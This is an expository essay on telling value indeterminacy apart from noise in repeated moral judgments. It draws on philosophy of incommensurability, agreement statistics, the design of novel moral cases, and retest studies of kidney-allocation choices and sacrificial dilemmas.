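# Measuring value indeterminacy from unstable judgments on novel cases

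## Indeterminate values, hidden answers and noisy answers

Value indeterminacy occurs when all of a person's or group's values together do not determine that one of two options is better or that the two are equal. Philosophers discuss it in hard choices between careers, duties or works of art. Researchers who collect moral judgments to study people or train AI systems see something similar when people answer the same question differently at different times. Indeterminacy is only one of several causes of this instability.

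A volunteer might be asked to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. On Monday she chooses patient A. On Thursday she reads the same descriptions and chooses patient B. Participants in kidney-allocation studies sometimes change their answers in this way.

Perhaps she slipped by skimming a line or pressing the wrong key. Slips are one source of noise, the variation in answers that comes from attention, slips, mood or sampling rather than from the values the researcher wants to measure. Perhaps she faced a near-tie, in which her values rank one option above the other, but so narrowly that a small error flips the answer. Or her values may favour one patient by a fair margin, but she can't tell which, so she guesses. The descriptions may also have left out something she needed, such as how long each patient can survive on dialysis, and she filled the gap differently on the two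 days. She may have changed her mind on Wednesday, in which case both answers were accurate when she gave them. Finally, her values may not determine a choice between A and B, and she chose because the form required it.

The switch alone does not show which of these is the case. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, treats a preference as a disposition to make a reasoned choice. He observes that people can lack a preference and still choose when they must, without resolving the conflict between their reasons. He adds that when a person's erratic choices leave her with something worse than she started with, a missing preference, a changed preference and irrationality explain the choices about equally well. A forced choice is therefore weak evidence that the person has a preference.

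Missing information and a change of mind are easier to exclude than the other explanations. More facts should help someone who lacks information, but they should not help if the values are indeterminate. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), describe hard comparisons as those that studying the alternatives or asking experts does not resolve. As for a change of mind, the philosopher John Broome pointed out, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, that it is not puzzling when someone repudiates her earlier choice, only when she endorses both choices at the same time. It is therefore worth asking the volunteer on Thursday what she now thinks of Monday's answer.

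### A range of permitted weights

A simple model makes the definition precise. Suppose the volunteer cares about how much a patient would benefit from the kidney and how long the patient has waited, and scores each from 0 to 10. Patient A scores 7 on benefit and 4 on waiting, while patient B scores 4 on benefit and 7 on waiting. If benefit has weight w and waiting has weight 1 − w, A's total is 4 + 3w and B's total is 7 − 3w. Each value of w gives one complete ranking of patients.

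Now suppose that her values require only that w be between 0.4 and 0.6, inclusive. Every ranking that comes from a weight in that range is admissible, meaning that it is compatible with everything she values.

| Weight on benefit | Patient A | Patient B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | neither |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 | A |

A is determinately better than B only if A comes first in every admissible ranking, and the two are determinately equal only if they tie in every one. Neither holds here, so this case is indeterminate. Her values still determine the answer in some other kidney cases. If A's benefit score were 9, A would win 6.0 to 5.8 even at the weight least favourable to it, so A would be determinately better. If the permitted range for the weight ran from 0.5 to 0.6, A would never rank below B. Her values would then leave open only whether A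 is better than B or equal to it, and she could safely choose A.

In the model, a near-tie has a single fixed weight. If that weight is exactly 0.51, A wins by 5.53 to 5.47. Only one ranking is admissible, so there is an answer, but the volunteer can miss it through a moment's inattention. A hidden answer also has a fixed weight, but the volunteer cannot discover it. If that weight is 0.42, B leads by 5.74 to 5.26, though she may still waver.

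A range such as 0.4 to 0.6 can arise because people form their values on a limited number of cases. Suppose the volunteer is firm that a patient with scores of 7 and 4 should come before one with 4 and 6, which requires w to be above 0.4. She is equally firm that a patient with 4 and 7 should come before one with 6 and 4, which requires w to be below 0.6. Nothing else in her experience narrows the range, and the choice between A and B falls in the gap. That choice is a novel case, meaning one unlike those on which the judge's values were formed or, for an AI model, unlike those in its training data (machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution). Novel cases are more likely to fall in a gap, but novelty does not guarantee indeterminacy, since the patient with a benefit score of 9 may be just as unfamiliar.

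Any finite set of choices is compatible with many weights, so a range estimated from a person's answers may reflect only a shortage of answers. Someone whose weight is exactly 0.42 could give the same two verdicts, and a researcher could still infer only a range from them. The definition therefore applies to values "taken in full". The weight is indeterminate only if nothing in the person's outlook, including what she would think after reflection, fixes it more precisely.

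### Four accounts of hard comparisons

Philosophers disagree about whether the weight can be open in that sense, and about what follows if it is.

On the epistemic view, the comparison always has an answer. Either one patient is better or they are exactly equal, and there only seems to be a gap because we are ignorant, perhaps incurably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some defenders of complete comparability argue from language, claiming that, as a matter of logic, one of any two things is at least as good as the other. If they are right, every reversal reflects a slip, a hidden answer, a gap in information or a change of mind, and there is no value indeterminacy. Whether that defeats attempts to measure it is a question for later.

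Joseph Raz held that some options are incommensurable, meaning that it is false that either is better and false that they are equal. His example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and the kidney model reproduces its pattern. If A's benefit score is raised from 7 to 7.5, the new patient is better than A at every weight, but still scores lower than B when w is 0.4 (5.4 against 5.8).

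Broome accepts the pattern and explains it by vagueness. He treats "better than" like "bald" or "redder than", with clear cases at either end and borderline cases between them. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, he uses a standard theory of vagueness on which a vague term has many permissible precise versions, called "sharpenings", and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. The sharpenings of "better than" are the same as admissible rankings. On each sharpening, A is better than B, worse than B or equal to B, but none of the three is true on every sharpening, so none is definitely true.

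The small improvement argument cannot show whether Raz or Broome is right because, as *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues, it fails to separate incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparatives produce. Broome also once argued that vagueness leaves no room for Raz's kind of incommensurability, but he now concedes that there are counterexamples to the principle this relied on. In *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), Rabinowicz also doubts Broome's conclusion and builds a model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist.

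Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Two items are "on a par" if they are comparable but none of those three relations holds between them. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. She claims that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Rabinowicz points out that this argument closely resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to make the difference. If comparability is itself vague, the argument does little to show that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable.

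Her argument against vagueness is stronger. When a man is borderline bald, people can settle the question by stipulating that he counts as bald, but stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves the question open. Similarly, a hospital can decree that the surgeon will toss a coin to decide who gets the kidney, but this doesn't show whose claim was better.

The dispute matters to anyone who studies repeated choices. Broome considers a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, torn between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. The student turns down a fairly safe passage one day and accepts a more dangerous one the next. On every sharpening, at least one of those choices was a mistake, although there may be no fact about which. Chang replies that such losses are permissible in hard cases, because people decide for themselves in those cases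 what direction to take. This is plausible for a career, but it applies poorly to a volunteer who isn't choosing the direction of her own life. She might pass over B on Monday and then prefer B on Thursday, after B's prospects have worsened a little.

The admissible-rankings model does not require a verdict on all this. Rabinowicz reads the rankings as preference orderings that reason permits. One option is better than another when reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par when reason permits preferring either. Options have to be compared within each ranking, so the model must not be reduced to a separate band of values for each option. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed such bands, with one item better than another only if its lowest value exceeds the other's highest. Rabinowicz finds the proposal unfit for the purpose, and Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and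 choice*, offers a proof that such bands are incompatible with parity. In the kidney example, patient A's total runs from 5.2 to 5.8 over the permitted weights, and the total of the patient with the slightly higher benefit score runs from 5.4 to 6.1. Under Gert's rule, the second patient would not count as better because the bands overlap, even though that patient scores higher at every permitted weight.

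### One person and a group

A group's values can be indeterminate on a case even when each member has a determinate answer. Suppose three committee members have exact weights of 0.42, 0.47 and 0.58, so the first two choose B and the third chooses A. Under majority rule, the committee's answer is B. If the committee has no rule for combining its members' values and treats all three outlooks as admissible, the case is indeterminate for the committee.

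Asking 100 people once each can also produce a 50 to 50 split. The group might consist of 50 firm supporters of A and 50 firm supporters of B, or of 100 people whose values leave the case open and who pick at random. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two possibilities, because firm supporters would not switch and about half of the people picking at random would. Even a firm split need not mean that anyone is mistaken. On the view that Rabinowicz adopts from Gert, two people with the same information and standards can rationally prefer opposite options.

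The difference between noise and indeterminacy matters because of Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy, the measurable stand-in that a system optimizes in place of what people value, drifts from its target under strong optimization. Suppose a developer trains an allocation program on volunteers' choices. If each volunteer has the same determinate answer and sometimes errs at random, averaging recovers that answer. The uncertainty in the share choosing A falls with the square root of the number of answers, from about 5 percentage points with 100 answers to half a point with 10,000. (Averaging does not remove an error that all the volunteers share, such as one caused by a slanted description.) If the volunteers' values don't settle the case, 10,000 answers give an equally precise share, perhaps 52% for A, but this share measures only how often people pick A when they have to choose. There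 is no fact that A is better for further data to reveal. A program that maximizes the resulting score will still favor A, and its developers will have no target against which to detect the drift.

### Reversal rates, noise floors and chance-corrected agreement

The simplest measure of instability is the reversal rate, the share of repeated questions that receive different answers. If the volunteer judges 20 pairs of patients on Monday and again on Thursday, and her choice differs on 5 of them, her reversal rate is 25%.

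The baseline for a reversal rate is the noise floor, which is the reversal rate when the same questions are repeated in the same wording. Suppose a researcher repeats 50 questions word for word and sees 6 reversals, a noise floor of 12%, then repeats 50 comparable questions in new wording and sees 15, or 30%. The new wording accounts for roughly 18 percentage points of the second rate. Despite its name, the noise floor may include some indeterminacy, because a person whose values leave a case open will also switch answers when the wording is identical.

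Agreement between two people, or between one person's answers on two days, raises another problem: some of it would arise by luck. Suppose two annotators, people who label cases for a researcher, each judge 100 cases and agree on 80. If each chose the younger patient in 80 cases, then two people answering at random at those rates would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa removes that part. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

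kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If each had chosen the younger patient in only 50 cases, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers use it when there are more than two annotators, some answers are missing or the answers lie on a scale. For the first pair of annotators, observed disagreement is 0.20 and expected disagreement is about 0.322, so alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa.

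Low agreement between people can have more than one cause. Two annotators who toss coins will have a kappa near 0 with each other, and so will two who hold firm but unrelated opinions. If each annotator answers the same questions again a week later, the kappa between her two sets of answers will be near 0 for the coin-tossers and 1 for the annotators with firm opinions.

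## Choosing cases that are new without being merely confusing

A reversal rate on unfamiliar cases is hard to interpret if those cases also differ from familiar ones in other ways. Suppose the volunteer reverses herself on 10% of ordinary kidney cases and on 30% of cases about minds copied onto computers. Her values may not settle many of the computer cases. But if those descriptions were twice as long, she may just have lost track of the details. When every novel case is long, no later analysis can separate the effect of novelty from that of length, so the researcher has to address this while choosing the cases.

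### Three kinds of novelty

Some cases are new only because they combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Suppose that in every case the volunteer has met, the patient who would benefit more had also waited longer. A patient who scores 8 on benefit and 7 on waiting beats one who scores 4 and 3 whatever the weights, so she has never had to decide how much each feature counts. Then she has to choose between a patient who scores 9 on benefit and 1 on waiting and another who scores 2 and 8. If her values are consistent with any weight on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on waiting, the patient who has waited longer leads by 5.6 to 4.2 when the weight on benefit is 0.4 and trails by 4.4 to 5.8 when it is 0.6.

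Other cases involve extreme amounts. Suppose someone counts a death as 10,000 points of harm and a one-day migraine as 1 point. She might add up all the points, or she might cap the total for migraines at 1,000 points. The two rules give the same answer in every choice that involves up to 1,000 migraines, so her ordinary judgments fit both. But a million migraines are a hundred times worse than a death under the first rule, and less bad than a death under the second.

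The most radical cases introduce a new kind of thing. A researcher might describe a digital mind, meaning a person who runs as software, and ask whether anyone has died if an engineer deletes one of two identical copies. *The Possibly Radical Ethical Implications of Animal and AI Consciousness* points out that philosophers disagree even about whether consciousness is enough to give a being moral rights. Telling participants that the copies are conscious therefore doesn't settle how much the copies matter.

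### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained how a concept that works well on old cases can fail to cover a new one. He called this "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts determine whether the term applies.

Waismann imagines an animal in the next room that looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Speakers have never had to decide whether such an animal would be a strange cat or a new species. Shapiro and Roberts take a more realistic example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, the word "mother". For a long time people could assume that the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Once technology separates these roles, the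 old use of the word does not determine which woman is the real mother.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make a vague word more precise in advance, for instance by agreeing that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They can't do the same for open texture because they don't know where the next gap will appear.

Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often shows up when something speakers took for granted turns out to be false. A researcher can therefore construct a novel case by listing what people take for granted about a concept and writing a case in which one of those assumptions is false. For example, people normally assume that a person has one body, has one continuous set of memories and cannot be duplicated. In a case about copied minds, the last assumption is false, but the rest of the story can stay ordinary.

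People can be unsure whether a word applies to a new case without being unsure what they value. A volunteer may not know whether to call two copies "two people" and still be sure which computer she would save from a fire. Researchers should therefore ask volunteers what to do, and avoid the disputed word where possible when describing the case. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers can respond to a new case by coining terms such as "gestational mother". If answers become stable once the description uses more exact terms, the earlier instability came from the wording.

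Some philosophers doubt that every concept has gaps of this kind. On a common view, a word such as "gold" refers to whatever natural kind science discovers, so future research can settle cases that present speakers can't. Someone who thinks "better" works the same way can take the epistemic view of novel moral cases. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, so his account leaves room for this view. A doubt about the giant cat might mean that there is no answer, or only that we can't be certain of it.

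### Moral theories that agree until the extremes

Scott Alexander makes a similar point about whole moral outlooks in his Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He starts with the fact that grip strength and arm strength are strongly correlated, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. For most comparisons, it doesn't matter which one "strength" refers to, but it does when comparing two very strong people.

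Alexander then imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. She can't tell from these examples whether happiness consists of positive emotion or satisfaction with one's life. If someone later asks her to compare a satisfied Finn who feels little positive emotion with a cheerful Costa Rican who is less satisfied, she will have an opinion anyway. He suspects that her opinion will depend on accidents of how she learned the word. Her answer could therefore be stable even though nothing in her examples supported it over the alternative.

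Alexander thinks moral theories were also formed from shared examples. Under utilitarianism, religious ethics and rule-based ethics, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. In extreme cases, the theories can conflict. Filling the universe with blissful rats might be right under utilitarianism, but a religious believer would find it abominable. Alexander concedes that correlated variables illustrate this poorly, because people with the strongest grips still have fairly strong arms. He prefers a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, where several lines share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region.

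Two people who follow different moral theories may disagree firmly without either of them reversing their judgment. Slate Star Codex also describes a person who understands morality as following all the theories at once and feels uneasy about every option when they diverge. That person might well reverse. The essay offers no data on how often this happens, but it suggests a way to find cases. The researcher writes down two or three theories that agree on familiar cases, works out where they disagree, and places the hard cases there.

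### Four confounds and a two-by-two design

Novel cases tend to be longer because the writer has to explain unfamiliar facts. They are also often underdescribed, because readers can't fill in what happens when a digital mind is paused as they can fill in what a hospital is like. They are harder to understand, so more answers come from misunderstanding. They may also be closer to near-ties, especially if the writer chose them for seeming difficult. Difficulty is a serious confound even in ordinary cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that answers to repeated kidney scenarios varied more when participants found the comparison difficult.

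A two-by-two design varies novelty and difficulty separately. In an easy case, every relevant consideration favours the same option. In a hard case, considerations conflict. Suppose the researcher asks every question twice and finds these reversal rates:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4% | 14% |
| Novel | 6% | 30% |

Novelty adds 2 percentage points to the rate for easy cases and 16 points to the rate for hard ones. The participants seem to understand the novel material, since they answer easy questions about it consistently and become less consistent when considerations conflict. If the rate for novel, easy cases had been 20%, novelty would have added 16 points to both rates, and general confusion would be the more natural explanation.

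The extra 14 points in the table do not measure indeterminacy, since unfamiliar material might also make people slightly more careless. The resulting reversals would occur mostly in the hard cases, where the options are closer. The design rules out some explanations, but testing the others requires examining errors and near-ties directly.

### A set of eight cases

The following set of cases uses two themes, the number of people affected and the copying of minds, so that each novel case has a familiar counterpart. In the first theme, a clinic has enough medicine for only one option. In the second, a fire crew has time for only one of the possible rescues.

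| Case | Type | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar, easy | Spare 3 people a one-day migraine | Spare 30 people the same migraine |
| 2 | Familiar, easy | Rescue a woman | Rescue her sofa |
| 3 | Familiar, hard | Spare one person a month of back pain | Spare 40 people a one-day migraine |
| 4 | Familiar, hard | Rescue one 20-year-old | Rescue two 70-year-olds |
| 5 | Novel, easy | Spare 3 million people a one-day migraine | Spare 3 billion people the same migraine |
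| 6 | Novel, easy | Rescue a computer that runs the only copy of a woman's mind | Rescue an identical computer that stores old invoices |
| 7 | Novel, hard | Spare one person 50 years of severe pain | Spare 3 billion people a one-day migraine |
| 8 | Novel, hard | Rescue one copied mind that has lived separately for 20 years | Rescue two copied minds that were a single mind until an hour ago |

Case 7 separates people who add up harms from people who don't. Three billion days of migraine come to about 8.2 million years, far more than 50 years, but many people deny that mild harms to different people add up. In case 8, someone who counts streams of experience will see two lives on one side and one on the other, while someone who counts distinct memories and characters may see roughly one on each side. The set leaves out new combinations of familiar features. These need four more cases, which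 can come from the kidney scores.

The easy cases also serve as control items, which nearly everyone should answer alike. Before the study, the researcher can try them on a separate group and keep only those on which, say, 95% agree. This matters most for case 6, because some participants may not accept that software can be conscious. The researcher should state in the story that each copied mind can feel pain, remembers its life and has no backup. The correct answer to the easy case also has to depend on the unfamiliar fact. If the alternative to rescuing the computer were an empty box, participants could choose correctly without understanding anything about copied minds.

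To equalize length, the researcher can explain copied minds on a separate page before the questions and give the familiar cases an equally long introduction on how fire crews work. Each case needs a comprehension check whose answer is in the text, such as "If the crew chooses A, how many copied minds survive?" For case 8, the answer is one. The researcher should also ask separately whether participants disregarded any stated facts when answering, since someone can remember that the copies feel pain and still refuse to believe it.

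Dropping everyone who fails a check can distort the comparison. If 5% of participants fail the checks on familiar cases and 25% fail the checks on novel ones, the remaining answers on the novel cases come from an unusually careful group. The researcher should fix the exclusion rule in advance and report the reversal rates with and without the excluded answers.

Participants also need a way to ask for more information. Offering this as a third answer would let them avoid every hard choice, so it works better as a follow-up. The participant chooses A or B, then says whether any further fact would help, and which one. If she asks whether the two copies in case 8 know about each other, the researcher can tell her and repeat the question later. If she keeps reversing her choice after she has every fact she asked for, missing information becomes a less likely explanation.

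Two cases of each type are enough to show the pattern but not to estimate one person's reversal rate, because the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researcher can write variants with different ages, numbers and names, or pool many participants. With 200 people, each type in this set would yield 400 pairs of repeated judgments.

### Does unfamiliarity itself make answers less stable?

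The closest evidence comes from consumer research. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) used unpleasant noises for one experiment because nobody would have experience choosing among them. After some initial exposure, 84 students each made 45 choices between pairs of noises that differed in loudness, duration and the points they earned for listening. They then divided 100 points among the noises to show how strongly they preferred each one. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated the rejected noise higher. Among students who had heard sample noises one at a time beforehand, violations fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine.

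In another of their experiments, 39 students chose 12 times among sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. Violations fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Even 49% is high, since random choices would produce violations about 67% of the time if no ratings were tied.

These results support the idea that people become more consistent as they practise making trade-offs, but they are weaker evidence about novelty. Neither experiment compared a familiar domain with an unfamiliar one, and the students already knew about microwaves. Hoeffler and Ariely also did not retest identical questions. They compared choices with ratings given at the end, so later choices were closer in time to the ratings. If preferences drifted during the session, violations would fall in the same way.

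The experiment with noises also shows that a novel domain can contain easy cases. One group of students practised on pairs of noises that differed only in how many points they earned. These students later felt surer of their preferences than students who had practised on real trade-offs, but the total number of violations did not differ significantly. Students' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for asking them the same question again.

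Researchers disagree about why practice reduces errors in people's choices. The economist Charles Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis holds that people have stable tastes but may have to learn them through experience. *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods* (Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig, 2014) builds a formal theory on this idea and argues that it can explain why errors decline with repetition. An online experiment in *Preference Discovery* found the predicted kind of learning, but with more error than the theory suggested. If Plott is right, people reverse their early choices because they haven't yet learned their own stable tastes.

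The rival view is that people construct their preferences while choosing. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after they had sampled it. Constructed preferences can become stable, as *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues, so stability after practice doesn't show that a preference was there from the start. It is uncertain how long constructed preferences last, and *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites one study in which they lasted for years and another in which they faded within minutes.

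The discovery account is harder to apply to the novel cases in the table. A student who chooses a noise hears it and can learn that she dislikes it. Someone who answers case 8 never finds out what it is like to have saved the right computer, so practice doesn't give them comparable feedback.

Studies of willingness to pay come closer to asking repeated questions about unfamiliar goods. Many use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay for something such as a cleaner lake. *Reliability and predictive validity of contingent values* (Kealy, Montgomery and Dovidio, 1990) describes analysts' doubts about whether such answers are reliable for environmental goods. *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods* (Brown, Kingsley and colleagues, 2008) gives those doubts only modest support. Its participants chose between pairs of public goods,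 private goods and sums of money, and became faster and more consistent as they went on. Their choices about public goods were only slightly less reliable than their choices about private ones. Because people rarely buy public goods themselves, this roughly compares less familiar choices with more familiar ones.

Retests over longer periods also find some instability. In *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006), interviewers asked members of the public to value a hypothetical health intervention three times in five weeks. Reliability was "acceptable but not substantial", and the average value shifted significantly between the first and second interviews. Independent random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so something systematic probably changed. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports that studies with two rounds of questions generally find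 significant differences in the structure of people's preferences.

These studies all concern noises, household products, health care and public goods. None retests judgments about copied minds or harms to billions of people. The studies make it plausible that inexperience lowers stability somewhat, but they don't show how often people would reverse their judgments about radically novel moral cases.

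### Why adaptive questions need care

A researcher with limited time may want to choose each question based on the previous answers, which computer scientists call active learning. This can reduce the number of questions needed to estimate how someone weighs different features, but it assumes that the person's answers come from reasonably stable preferences.

Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption by simulation. They created artificial participants who mostly scored each option by adding up its weighted features, and asked each one up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One fits a boundary between pairs in which the first option should win and pairs in which the second should, then selects the pair closest to it as the next question. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many possible preferences and selects the question whose answer should be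 most informative about them. The researchers then measured how well each method predicted answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

In some simulations, the participant's weights changed partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well, and it overtook random questioning within about 20 questions after a switch to entirely new weights. With ten features and a late change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions based on answers that no longer applied. Both also lost much of their advantage when the model was a poor match for how the participant decided, for example because it left out many features the participant relied on.

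The simulations of noise are the most relevant to indeterminacy. In one version, the simulated participant had fixed weights, and random error was added after she scored the options, as with slips on near-ties. The Bayesian method still did better than random questioning. In the other version, the participant drew slightly different weights for every question, and both adaptive methods did about as well as random questioning at almost every level of noise. A volunteer whose values permit a range of weights might behave like this second participant, using 0.45 on one question and 0.55 on the next. Real people may be unstable in other ways, but in these simulations the advantage over random questioning disappeared under the kind of variation that researchers studying indeterminacy want to detect.

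Adaptive selection also interferes with the two-by-two design. Suppose the volunteer's early answers suggest a weight of 0.5 on benefit. The method that looks for pairs near the boundary will favour choices like the one between patients A and B, who tie at that weight. This fills the study with predicted near-ties, so the reversal rate rises because of how the method picked the questions. Different participants receive different questions, so their rates are no longer comparable. And a model that allows only one weight will still produce a single best estimate, even if the volunteer's values permit every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

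A safer procedure is to measure reversals on a fixed set of cases in random order. The researcher can ask adaptive questions in a separate session first to get a rough estimate of the participant's weights, then use that estimate to choose some fixed cases with small predicted gaps and others with large ones. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding some early answers if they are likely to be unstable. For a study of indeterminacy, it is better to keep those answers and analyse them separately, since practice may have helped the participant discover an answer or led her to construct one.

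## Asking the same person again

Once the cases are fixed, the researcher can ask the same person about each one several times, which is called a retest. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that surveys used to build people's moral judgments into AI systems almost always question each participant only once, so nobody can tell whether the answers would have been the same on another day.

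### Designing a retest

If the volunteer sees a case again after ten minutes, she may remember her answer and repeat it to look consistent, but after a year she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Researchers who retest moral judgments often wait a few days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), left six to eight days between rounds. Boerstler and colleagues held up to ten sessions over two weeks, and Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), held up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average.

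Two answers per case are enough to estimate a reversal rate for a group, but they reveal little about one person. If someone chooses patient A with probability p each time, independently of her earlier answers, two of her answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. A single pair of answers can only match or differ, so it can't show whether her p is 0.9 or 0.5, but ten answers usually can.

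Asking a third time helps to distinguish wavering from a change of mind. Someone who has really changed her mind from A to B should say B again. If answers are independent draws with probability p of A, half of those who switched between the first two answers will switch back on the third, whatever the value of p. This is because switches from A to B are as common as switches from B to A, and people switch back with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. When p is 0.9, most people who went from A to B will switch back, but few who went from B to A will.

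Response stability, the share of a person's answers that match her most frequent one, needs many repeats because chance inflates it. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who answers by tossing a coin averages 75% after two answers, 66% after six and 62% after ten. A stability of 65% may therefore reflect only guessing.

Researchers disguise the repeats so that participants judge each case afresh. Boerstler and colleagues hid six repeated pairs of kidney patients among dozens of random ones, switched which patient appeared on the left, and changed the order of the features. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept their stories the same but gave the characters new names. Switching sides also exposes a participant who always clicks on the left. She would look perfectly stable if patient A always appeared there, but with random sides she chooses A about half the time. But a reversal may also come from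 the new layout, so the reversal rate for shuffled questions does not measure noise alone. Repeating a few cases with the layout unchanged would show how much the shuffling adds to the rate.

Attention checks identify people who aren't reading. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong added a story that looked like the others but ended with an instruction to select a particular answer. Boerstler and colleagues included patients who would lose years of life by receiving the kidney. These checks can miss someone who misreads one line in an otherwise careful session. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues added a window to catch wrong clicks, which named the chosen patient and asked for confirmation. Participants went back to change their answers in fewer than 2% of trials, so wrong clicks probably explain little of the instability that remained.

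Repeats within a session serve a different purpose from repeats across sessions. The volunteer's mood, surroundings and convictions hardly change during a session of about 20 minutes. If she reverses herself on 12% of pairs within a session and 18% across sessions, the extra 6 points come from something that differs between days, such as tiredness or a change of mind. The 12% could reflect carelessness, indeterminacy or both. Keswani and colleagues, like Boerstler and colleagues in their second study, collected both kinds of repeat, but their main stability figures pool the two.

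### How often people reverse

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one person's death to save others. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can divert it into a room with one. Participants rated whether she should do so from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers recruited 461 people, of whom 288 completed the first two rounds and passed the attention checks.

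The correlation between the two rounds of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study of such dilemmas. A correlation measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another, so it doesn't show how many changed their verdict. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for the gas leak. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6 points on average, so many moved further than the minimum of two points, from 3 to 5.

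Most of the reversals came from participants who reversed on only one or two dilemmas, not from a few careless people. In the first two rounds, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma, 16% on two and 5% on more. If participants each had a 14% chance of reversing on every dilemma, the figures would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%.

Reconsidering the dilemmas doesn't seem to explain most of the reversals. In the third round, 16% of participants reported that they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking also did little to predict who reversed.

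The third round tests this more directly. Participants who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing on it again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence against changes of mind based on reasons, which they would expect to last. Given the overall reversal rates, this implies that roughly a third of those who reversed did so again, though the estimate is approximate because the odds come from a model that adjusts for differences between participants and dilemmas. A third is lower than the half expected from independent draws, so a minority of the changes may have lasted.

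Evidence from much longer intervals also suggests that gradual changes of mind cause few of these reversals. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, an earlier thesis on the same experiment, Rehren (2020) compared the dilemmas with another team's data on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In that questionnaire, people rate their agreement with short moral statements. After two and a half years, 13 to 20% of ratings had crossed the midpoint, depending on the type of statement, which is not much higher than the 14% for dilemmas after one week. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and Rehren found no sign that the other team had screened out careless participants.

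In the kidney studies, stability depended on the pair. Boerstler and colleagues' second study had 52 participants who answered at least half of the 600 questions. Average stability ranged from 99.0% to 99.6% on three uncontroversial pairs, where over 99% of all choices went to the same patient, and from 85.8% to 87.9% on three controversial pairs.

Participants were almost evenly split on one of the controversial pairs, with 53% of choices favoring patient A. She would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years and work twice as many hours, but had no dependants and had waited only three years. They also differed in weight. Average stability on this pair was 86%, compared with about 60% if everyone had guessed, so most of the split came from people with fairly firm answers who disagreed with one another. On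 each controversial pair, 15 to 23 participants chose the same patient every time, and only three or four divided their choices almost evenly.

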